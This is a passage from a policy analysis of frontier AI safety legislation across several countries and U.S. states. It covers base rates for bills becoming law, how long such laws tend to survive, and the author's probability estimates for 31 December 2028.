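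China has moved much more slowly on a comprehensive AI law than on narrow rules. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. Legislators instead added a short provision on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. A general law would force the agencies to settle who is in charge and how to balance control with growth, which they can postpone under narrow rules.

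How long China's AI rules last depends on whether the leadership's priorities stay the same. No opposition party can win power and repeal the rules, and companies have little chance of overturning them in court. But the agencies that wrote them can revise them quickly or stop enforcing them, and outsiders might not notice. So far, the agencies have mostly added requirements.

### Japan and Brazil

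Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, about three months after the government submitted it. The law sets up a government strategy and asks companies to cooperate, but it has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The law was easy to adopt and imposes few duties, so nobody has much reason to repeal it.

Brazil's Senate passed a more demanding bill in December 2024. It would ban some uses of AI, require assessments of high-risk systems and allow fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation. Before the vote, senators removed social media algorithms from the high-risk list after objections from technology companies and right-wing parties. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

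### Which predictors hold across political systems?

| Country | Duties | Stage reached | Main obstacle | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (AIDA) | Risk management for high-impact systems, later also general-purpose ones | Committee in the first chamber | Vague text, late amendments, no majority | Died in January 2025; C-34 covers chatbots only |
| United Kingdom | Binding rules for the most powerful models, never specified | Promise | Ministers' fear of losing access to models | Business secretary rejected a law in December 2026 |
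| South Korea | Risk management for very large models, plus high-impact and labelling rules | In force | Unclear duties, light penalties | No fines until at least January 2027 |
| China | Registration, security assessments, content and labelling rules | Narrow rules in force | Agencies have not settled a general law | General law left out of the 2025 plan |
| Japan | Cooperation with the government | In force | None serious | No penalties |
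| Brazil | Bans, assessments and fines | Passed by the Senate | Second chamber | Pending at the end of 2025 |

Executive support mattered in every country, as Baumgartner and colleagues found it did in Washington, but it was enough only where the government also controlled the legislative timetable. Canada's ministers wanted AIDA but could not get it through committee. British ministers could have passed a bill at almost any time and chose not to. In South Korea, the opposition held a majority in the Assembly and supported the act, so the president's fall made little difference.

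Lighter duties also help a bill pass. Japan and South Korea passed laws with much weaker penalties than those in Brazil's bill, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed the lighter SB 53. Vagueness predicts failure less reliably than critics of Canada's AIDA suggest, since South Korea's act also left important details to later decrees and passed almost unanimously. Vague wording seems to do the most damage when legislators do not trust the government that will fill in the details.

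A lack of large domestic AI developers can make it easier or harder for a country to regulate AI companies. It should be easier because foreign companies bear the cost, and South Korea fits this pattern. But Britain, where most of the leading models also come from American companies, fears that those companies will withhold their models if it regulates them.

The 2026 incidents prompted official statements in Britain and came just before the Korean bill on dangerous models. By early December, none of the six countries had passed a new frontier AI safety law in response. The sample is small and includes only places that tried or promised to legislate, so none of these patterns supports a precise estimate.

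### Do governments copy one another's delays?

Governments copy one another's laws. Canada's 2023 amendments adopted parts of the EU AI Act's approach, and Brazil's bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's law does. It is harder to show that governments copy delays, because several may slow down independently for the same reason. The European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI systems because standards were late, and South Korea announced its grace period at about the same time. Companies in both places lacked clear instructions, which is enough to explain both decisions.

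South Korea is also the best evidence that countries don't automatically copy Europe. Its act took effect two months after the Commission's proposal, when Korean ministers could easily have cited Europe to ask for a postponement.

There is clearer evidence of pressure from the United States. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government that has just made such a concession has good reason to be careful about a new law aimed at American AI companies. Stevenson and da Mota instead argue, in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, that Canada should put its effort into coordinating the rules it already has.

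Smaller countries can also delay one another by waiting for joint action. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September 2026 that his country was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Reynolds's objection to acting alone has a similar effect. A developer could more easily give up one medium-sized market than five, so countries that legislated together would have less reason to fear that it would leave. But if each waits for the others to commit first, none may pass a law, even if every government would have joined a common one.

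## How long are frontier AI safety laws likely to last?

Forecasting where frontier AI safety laws will stand at the end of 2028 requires two base rates, one for how often bills pass and one for how often legislatures keep the laws they pass. The best figure for the second is the 4% to 5% chance each year that a young American federal programme ends or changes substantially.

### How often bills become law

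Congress enacts about 4% of its bills. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) covers 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 became law.

Most bills die in committee. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) followed 51,762 House bills from 1993 to early 2011 and found that committees recommended only 13.2% of them. Nearly 90% of the recommended bills then passed the House. In Nay's data, 4.3% of House bills became law, which suggests that roughly two-thirds of the bills that passed the House failed in the Senate or were vetoed. This estimate is approximate because the two studies cover different years.

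State legislatures pass AI bills at a higher rate, though the rate depends on which bills are included and when a bill counts as successful. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* includes any bill related to AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and counts a bill as successful once both chambers have passed it. For 2026, the number of bills comes from Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) and the number of laws from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

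| Bills | Number | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bills in Congress, 2001–2015 | 68,863 | 2,513 | 4% |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| State bills affecting private AI development or use, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| State frontier AI safety bills, 2025 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| State AI bills, 2026, up to 1 July | Over 1,500 | 109 | 7% |

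The 2026 share will rise, because California and several other states were still in session on 1 July. The number of laws by that date was only slightly below the 121 that Brennen had counted by 1 July 2025.

Most of these laws require little of AI companies. Of the 144 that MultiState counted for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates and 22 bound only public bodies. Only 28 placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI. These counts also don't show how much bills were weakened before they passed. Texas passed a widely discussed AI law in 2025, but only after legislators had removed many of the duties it would have placed on companies.

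Frontier AI safety bills did surprisingly well in 2025 compared with bills resembling Colorado's law on AI discrimination. Two of the 12 frontier bills became law, while the 33 Colorado-style bills that MultiState found made little progress. But a sample this small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. In 2026 a handful of states considered frontier bills, and by July only Illinois had passed one. Connecticut adopted the whistleblower protection but left out the duties to assess risks and report incidents.

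### What the prediction models learned

Forecasts can improve on a flat base rate by accounting for which bills tend to pass. Yano and colleagues trained a logistic regression on House bills from 1993 to early 2009, then tested it on the 6,571 bills of the next Congress. Their simplest version used facts about the sponsor and the committee. They then added an estimate of how the committee's chair would vote, based on the chair's past votes on similarly worded bills, and finally the words of the bill.

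| Method | Wrong predictions | Survivors found, out of 828 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that every bill dies | 12.6% | 0 |
| Sponsor and committee | 11.8% | 119 |
| Also the chair's likely vote | 10.8% | 232 |
| Sponsor, committee and the bill's words | 9.8% | 287 |
| Everything combined | 9.6% | 314 |

Much of the prediction depended on the sponsor's party. A bill was two to five times as likely to survive committee if its sponsor belonged to the majority. The words "interior" and "resources" predicted survival, probably because they appear in uncontroversial bills that transfer local land, while "energy" and "security" predicted failure. The researchers suggest that legislators often write bills on subjects like energy and security to take a position, with little hope of passing them. However, bills that a separate classifier identified as important and urgent had higher predicted chances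 of survival. A frontier AI bill could fall into either the position-taking group or the important and urgent one.

Nay's model predicts whether a bill will become law, which is harder to forecast because fewer bills get that far. It combines the bill's text with facts such as the sponsor's party, the sponsor's years in Congress and the number of cosponsors. Given the original texts of a randomly chosen bill that became law and a randomly chosen bill that failed, the model assigned the successful bill the higher probability about 85% of the time. It did so 83% of the time using only facts about the sponsor and the political setting, and 76% using only the text. With the most recent version of each bill, the combined model did so 96% of the time.

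Much of that improvement comes from bills that are already advancing. Legislators never changed 87% of the bills in the data, because those bills did not advance, so a long, revised text is a sign of progress. This helps a forecaster who is tracking a bill week by week, but not one forecasting two years ahead.

The Affordable Care Act shows that forecasters who follow one bill number can also miss a law that passes inside another bill. The model's estimate of the act's chance of becoming law was 23% at introduction and 60% shortly before enactment. But the act's bill, H.R. 3590, began as a short text on housing tax for members of the armed forces, and the Senate replaced its contents with 906 pages of health law. All 296 other bills with the act's name in their titles failed.

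Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill itself will probably expire in January 2027, but its text could return in a new bill or as part of a defence bill.

If the bill is reintroduced, its lead sponsor should probably be a Democrat. In the two most recent Congresses in Yano and colleagues' data, both with Democratic majorities, committees recommended 18.0% and 14.5% of Democrats' bills but only 8.5% and 8.1% of Republicans'. Lori Trahan, one of the cosponsors, will be in the majority from January, unlike Obernolte. Making her the lead sponsor would not double the bill's chances, though, because majority members also tend to write bills that the committee's chair already likes.

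### Multiplying the three hurdles

A law can fail after adoption, so a forecast has to multiply three chances:

*chance of being in force later = chance of adoption × chance of taking effect × chance of being kept*

Suppose a bill has an even chance of passing. If it passes, it has an 80% chance of taking effect with its main duties intact, and if it does, an 80% chance of keeping them until the date in question. The chance that those duties are in force on that date is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so they are about half as likely to be in force as not.

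The chance of taking effect applies only to bills that pass, which are not a random sample of all bills. A strict bill, for instance, might pass only after a disaster, and so start with more public support than an ordinary law. A bill that passes because its sponsors removed the disputed duties may also last well. The forecaster must therefore decide beforehand which duties count, because otherwise a bill could be counted as surviving after losing all the duties that made it worth forecasting.

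For a law already in force, the only remaining uncertainty is whether it will be kept. If legislators or courts have a constant 10% chance each year of repealing or diluting it, it has an 81% chance of remaining intact after two years and a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) after five.

The risk is probably higher at first, since new laws have few of the protections that come with use. If the yearly risk is 20% for two years and 5% for the next three, 64% of laws remain intact after two years, compared with 81% under the constant risk. After five years, 55% remain intact, about the same as under the constant risk. A forecast that ends in 2028 therefore depends heavily on the risk assumed for the early years.

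### Adjusting without counting a cause twice

A base rate leaves out what makes a particular law unusual, such as an executive who supports it or duties that match what companies already do. The usual adjustment converts the base rate into odds and multiplies them by a factor for each feature. When several features share a cause, this counts some of the same evidence more than once.

California's SB 53 had weak duties, the endorsement of the large developer Anthropic and the support of an expert panel. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because its duties were weak, and the bill's sponsor had rewritten it to match the experts' report. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and decides that each feature triples the odds. Counting all three separately gives odds of 6.75, or 87%. If they all measure the same thing, the odds should triple only once, which gives 43%.

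The truth is probably somewhere in between. A sensible approach is to apply the full factor to the feature that seems most basic, here the weak duties, and then estimate how much each of the others would change the forecast for somebody who already knew the duties were weak. If the endorsement adds a factor of 1.3 and the report 1.2, the result is 54%. Nobody has measured these factors for AI laws, so the calculation is useful mainly because the forecaster has to state how much the features overlap.

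A forecaster who starts from the one-in-six rate for state frontier bills would make the same error by then raising the estimate because a bill relies on transparency, since both successful bills in that small group did too.

### Estimates for 31 December 2028

The probabilities below are the author's estimates. In the EU and South Korea, "main duties" means assessing and reducing severe risks and reporting incidents. In the American states, it means publishing and following a safety framework and reporting incidents. A duty that legislators have postponed beyond the end of 2028 counts as lost.

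| Statement about 31 December 2028 | Author's estimate | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission can enforce the EU's general-purpose AI rules with their main duties intact | 80–92% | It completes a case against a large developer | It proposes an omnibus that reopens these rules |
| California can enforce SB 53 with its main duties intact | 70–82% | Congress passes a federal floor | A committee in Congress approves a federal ceiling |
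| New York can enforce the RAISE Act with its main duties intact | 65–80% | A first year without a serious lawsuit | A court freezes the law |
| Congress has enacted a binding frontier AI law | 15–35% | President Trump names duties he would sign | Senate talks stall again in 2027 |
| Federal law has displaced the main duties in state frontier laws | 10–25% | Democrats offer pre-emption in exchange for strict duties | Democratic leaders rule it out |
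| South Korea's grace period is over and its duties on very large models are intact | 58–78% | The ministry sets a date for fines | The National Assembly postpones the duties |
| South Korea has ordered or fined a developer over those duties | 10–25% | The ministry opens an investigation of a named developer | The ministry extends the grace period |

**The EU.** At a yearly risk of 4% to 5%, the rules would have about a 91% chance of surviving two years. The current Commission's preference for simplifying rules and the possibility of American trade pressure lower that figure. The 2026 omnibus took only eight months, so there is time for another before the end of 2028. But legislators left these rules alone when they rewrote other parts of the AI Act in 2026, and developers already have a code of practice to follow. Weighing these factors gives an estimate of about 87%. A court ruling that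 the act does not cover internal testing would weaken the rules but would not change this estimate much, because the duties for models on the market would remain.

The central estimate is a 26% chance that a binding federal bill becomes law. It assumes a 40% chance that both chambers pass the same bill and, if they do, a 65% chance that the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The 65% figure is this high, even though the president opposes strict rules, because a bill needs some Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and they are more likely to support one he has signalled he will accept.

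The 4% base rate is too low for this question because it applies to a single bill. If eight frontier bills each had an independent 4% chance of passing, there would be a 28% chance that at least one passed. Their chances are not independent, since one president could veto them all, but Democrats will control the timetable and several developers want a law. Brennen also reports that the Trump administration has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds. The administration therefore accepts some government control over models, even though it opposes state frontier laws.

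Federal law has an estimated 17% chance of pre-empting the state frontier AI laws. The chance that Trump signs a federal law with its own duties for developers is about 26%. He wants a single national rule, so such a law would have perhaps a 60% chance of displacing the state laws, which makes the combined probability about 16%. The estimate includes one more percentage point for the unlikely case that a federal law displaces the state laws without imposing any duties in return.

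**California and New York.** A federal law (17%), a court ruling (4%) or California's own legislators (5%) could remove SB 53's duties. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each (0.83 × 0.96 × 0.95) gives a 76% chance that the duties survive. The estimate for New York is 73%, because its law has not taken effect yet and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents gives developers slightly more to challenge.

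The risk from courts is low partly because litigation is slow. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which thinks pre-emption should come from Congress, points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and that the Justice Department would have a harder time with its own cases than it had joining xAI's. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome.

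Federal threats may weaken state laws even if Congress never acts. Brennen found that 29 states had passed AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, and that legislators had moved towards child safety and data centres, which Trump's executive order exempted. However, both subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway, and the states that passed no AI laws did not differ noticeably from the others in party or in how much federal broadband money they had at stake.

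The forecast counts SB 53 as lost even if Congress replaces it with a stricter federal law. The chance that a large Californian developer has some binding state or federal frontier AI duty at the end of 2028 is therefore higher than the chance that SB 53 survives, at about 90%, provided that the federal duties have started by then.

**South Korea.** The 68% estimate is the product of two assumed probabilities: an 80% chance that the ministry ends its promise not to fine anyone, and an 85% chance that the duties on very large models are still intact. An order or fine is much less likely. The duties cover few developers, and the ministry also has the job of promoting the industry. It must also issue an order before it can fine a developer for neglecting risk management.

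The ranges reflect uncertainty about the inputs. For a federal law, lowering only the chance of passage, from 40% to 25%, reduces the estimate from 26% to 16%.

### Why the outcomes move together

The same federal law could displace both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the risks to the two laws were independent, the chance that both survive would be 76% × 73%, or 55%, and the chance that both fail would be 7%. Accounting for the shared risk raises these figures to 66% and 18%.

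A trade threat would also put pressure on the EU and South Korea at the same time. If Washington threatened tariffs over rules for American AI companies, the European Commission might propose weakening the EU's rules and the Korean ministry might extend its grace period within weeks of each other. Britain and Canada would have another reason to delay legislation. The American state laws would be largely unaffected.

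If an AI model helped cause mass deaths, Congress would be more likely to pass a frontier law, and European and Korean regulators would find it easier to enforce theirs. But a federal law might displace California's and New York's, so the same disaster could end those state laws sooner while making developers' duties stricter.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a smaller effect of this kind. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, but House leaders had other plans for that month. An incident can therefore improve a bill's prospects while also adding to the duties it would impose, and the extra duties may bring new opponents.

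### What other forecasters expected

Several platforms have published probabilities for AI laws. Their questions differ enough that the numbers are hard to compare.

In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the strictest question on a federal law, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would enact binding rules on AI systems before 2026, excluding executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws. The final combined forecast from its many participants was 1%, and no such law passed. The forecast was correct, but it was easy by the end because forecasters could see that no bill was close to a vote.

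Prediction markets gave higher odds for 2026. In March, traders on Kalshi, a betting exchange, put the chance of a law regulating AI by 1 January 2027 at 32%, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. A law that only stopped companies from using language models for one purpose, such as dealing with customers, would also count. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* stood at 37% in January 2026, but an executive order would also have counted, and hardly anyone had traded. A narrower option, federal limits on models above a certain size or amount of computing power, stood at 13% in October 2025 in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*.

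The estimate of 15% to 35% for a federal frontier law counts only laws that impose duties specific to the most capable models. It is therefore more cautious than the broad markets were about 2026 alone, even though it covers two more years and a new Congress. The range allows for Smith's expectation that the midterms will improve the chances of a federal standard.

The probability on Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026. The market would resolve yes even if the law displaced only some kinds of state AI rules, or only penalised states for having them. The estimate of 10% to 25% is specifically for the displacement of frontier laws, which is less likely, but it covers two more years.

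Forecasts of governors' decisions have been less certain. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked in *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) whether New York's RAISE Act would become law before 7 February 2026. The page shows a crowd forecast of 59%, up 28 percentage points in a single day. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators weakened it, a possibility the question did not cover.

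Expert surveys have mostly asked about AI's risks and capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closest to covering legislation. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public when a major government will restrict the release of a model. A government could impose such a restriction by executive order, so the answers would be a poor guide to whether a legislature will pass a law.

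Vague questions also make forecasters look better than they are. The yearly State of AI Report predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump's order instead used lawsuits and funding against the laws, and the Supreme Court did not rule. State of AI Report (2026) graded the prediction "partial", although it was wrong if every part had to be true.

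### What one correct forecast is worth

In early September 2025 Dean Ball, who had recently left his post as a White House AI adviser, told Transformer he had "roughly 75% confidence" that SB 53 would be signed by the end of the month. Ball had criticised SB 1047, so his forecast did not simply reflect a wish for a stricter law. The Office of the Governor of California announced that Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. That was one day before Ball's deadline, but Newsom had until mid-October to decide, so he could easily have signed too late for the forecast to be right.

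Ball's forecast was more accurate than the betting market's. On 13 September, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 52%, even though its question allowed until the end of the year and accepted any suitable AI safety bill. By then Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Ball scored (1 − 0.75)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.06, and the market scored 0.23.

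A year earlier, the same platform had forecast well. On 20 September 2024, nine days before Newsom vetoed the bill, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the probability of a veto at 77%. In a forum discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant started from Newsom's base veto rate of 15%, which includes the many routine bills that nobody asks a governor to veto.

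None of this shows whether Ball is *calibrated*, meaning that the things he gives a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. Suppose the alternative is that he is overconfident, and his "75%" predictions come true only half the time. His success was 1.5 times as likely if he is calibrated (0.75 ÷ 0.5), so somebody who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now think there is only a 60% chance that he is calibrated, up from 50%. A veto of SB 53 would not have refuted him either, since a calibrated forecaster is wrong on a quarter of such predictions.

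A longer record is much more informative. If a forecaster made 20 independent predictions at 75% and 15 came true, that result would be about 14 times as likely for a calibrated forecaster as for the overconfident one. Frontier AI laws provide few chances to make that many independent predictions. The seven estimates for 2028 will be a weak test of their author because one federal law could settle four of them at once.
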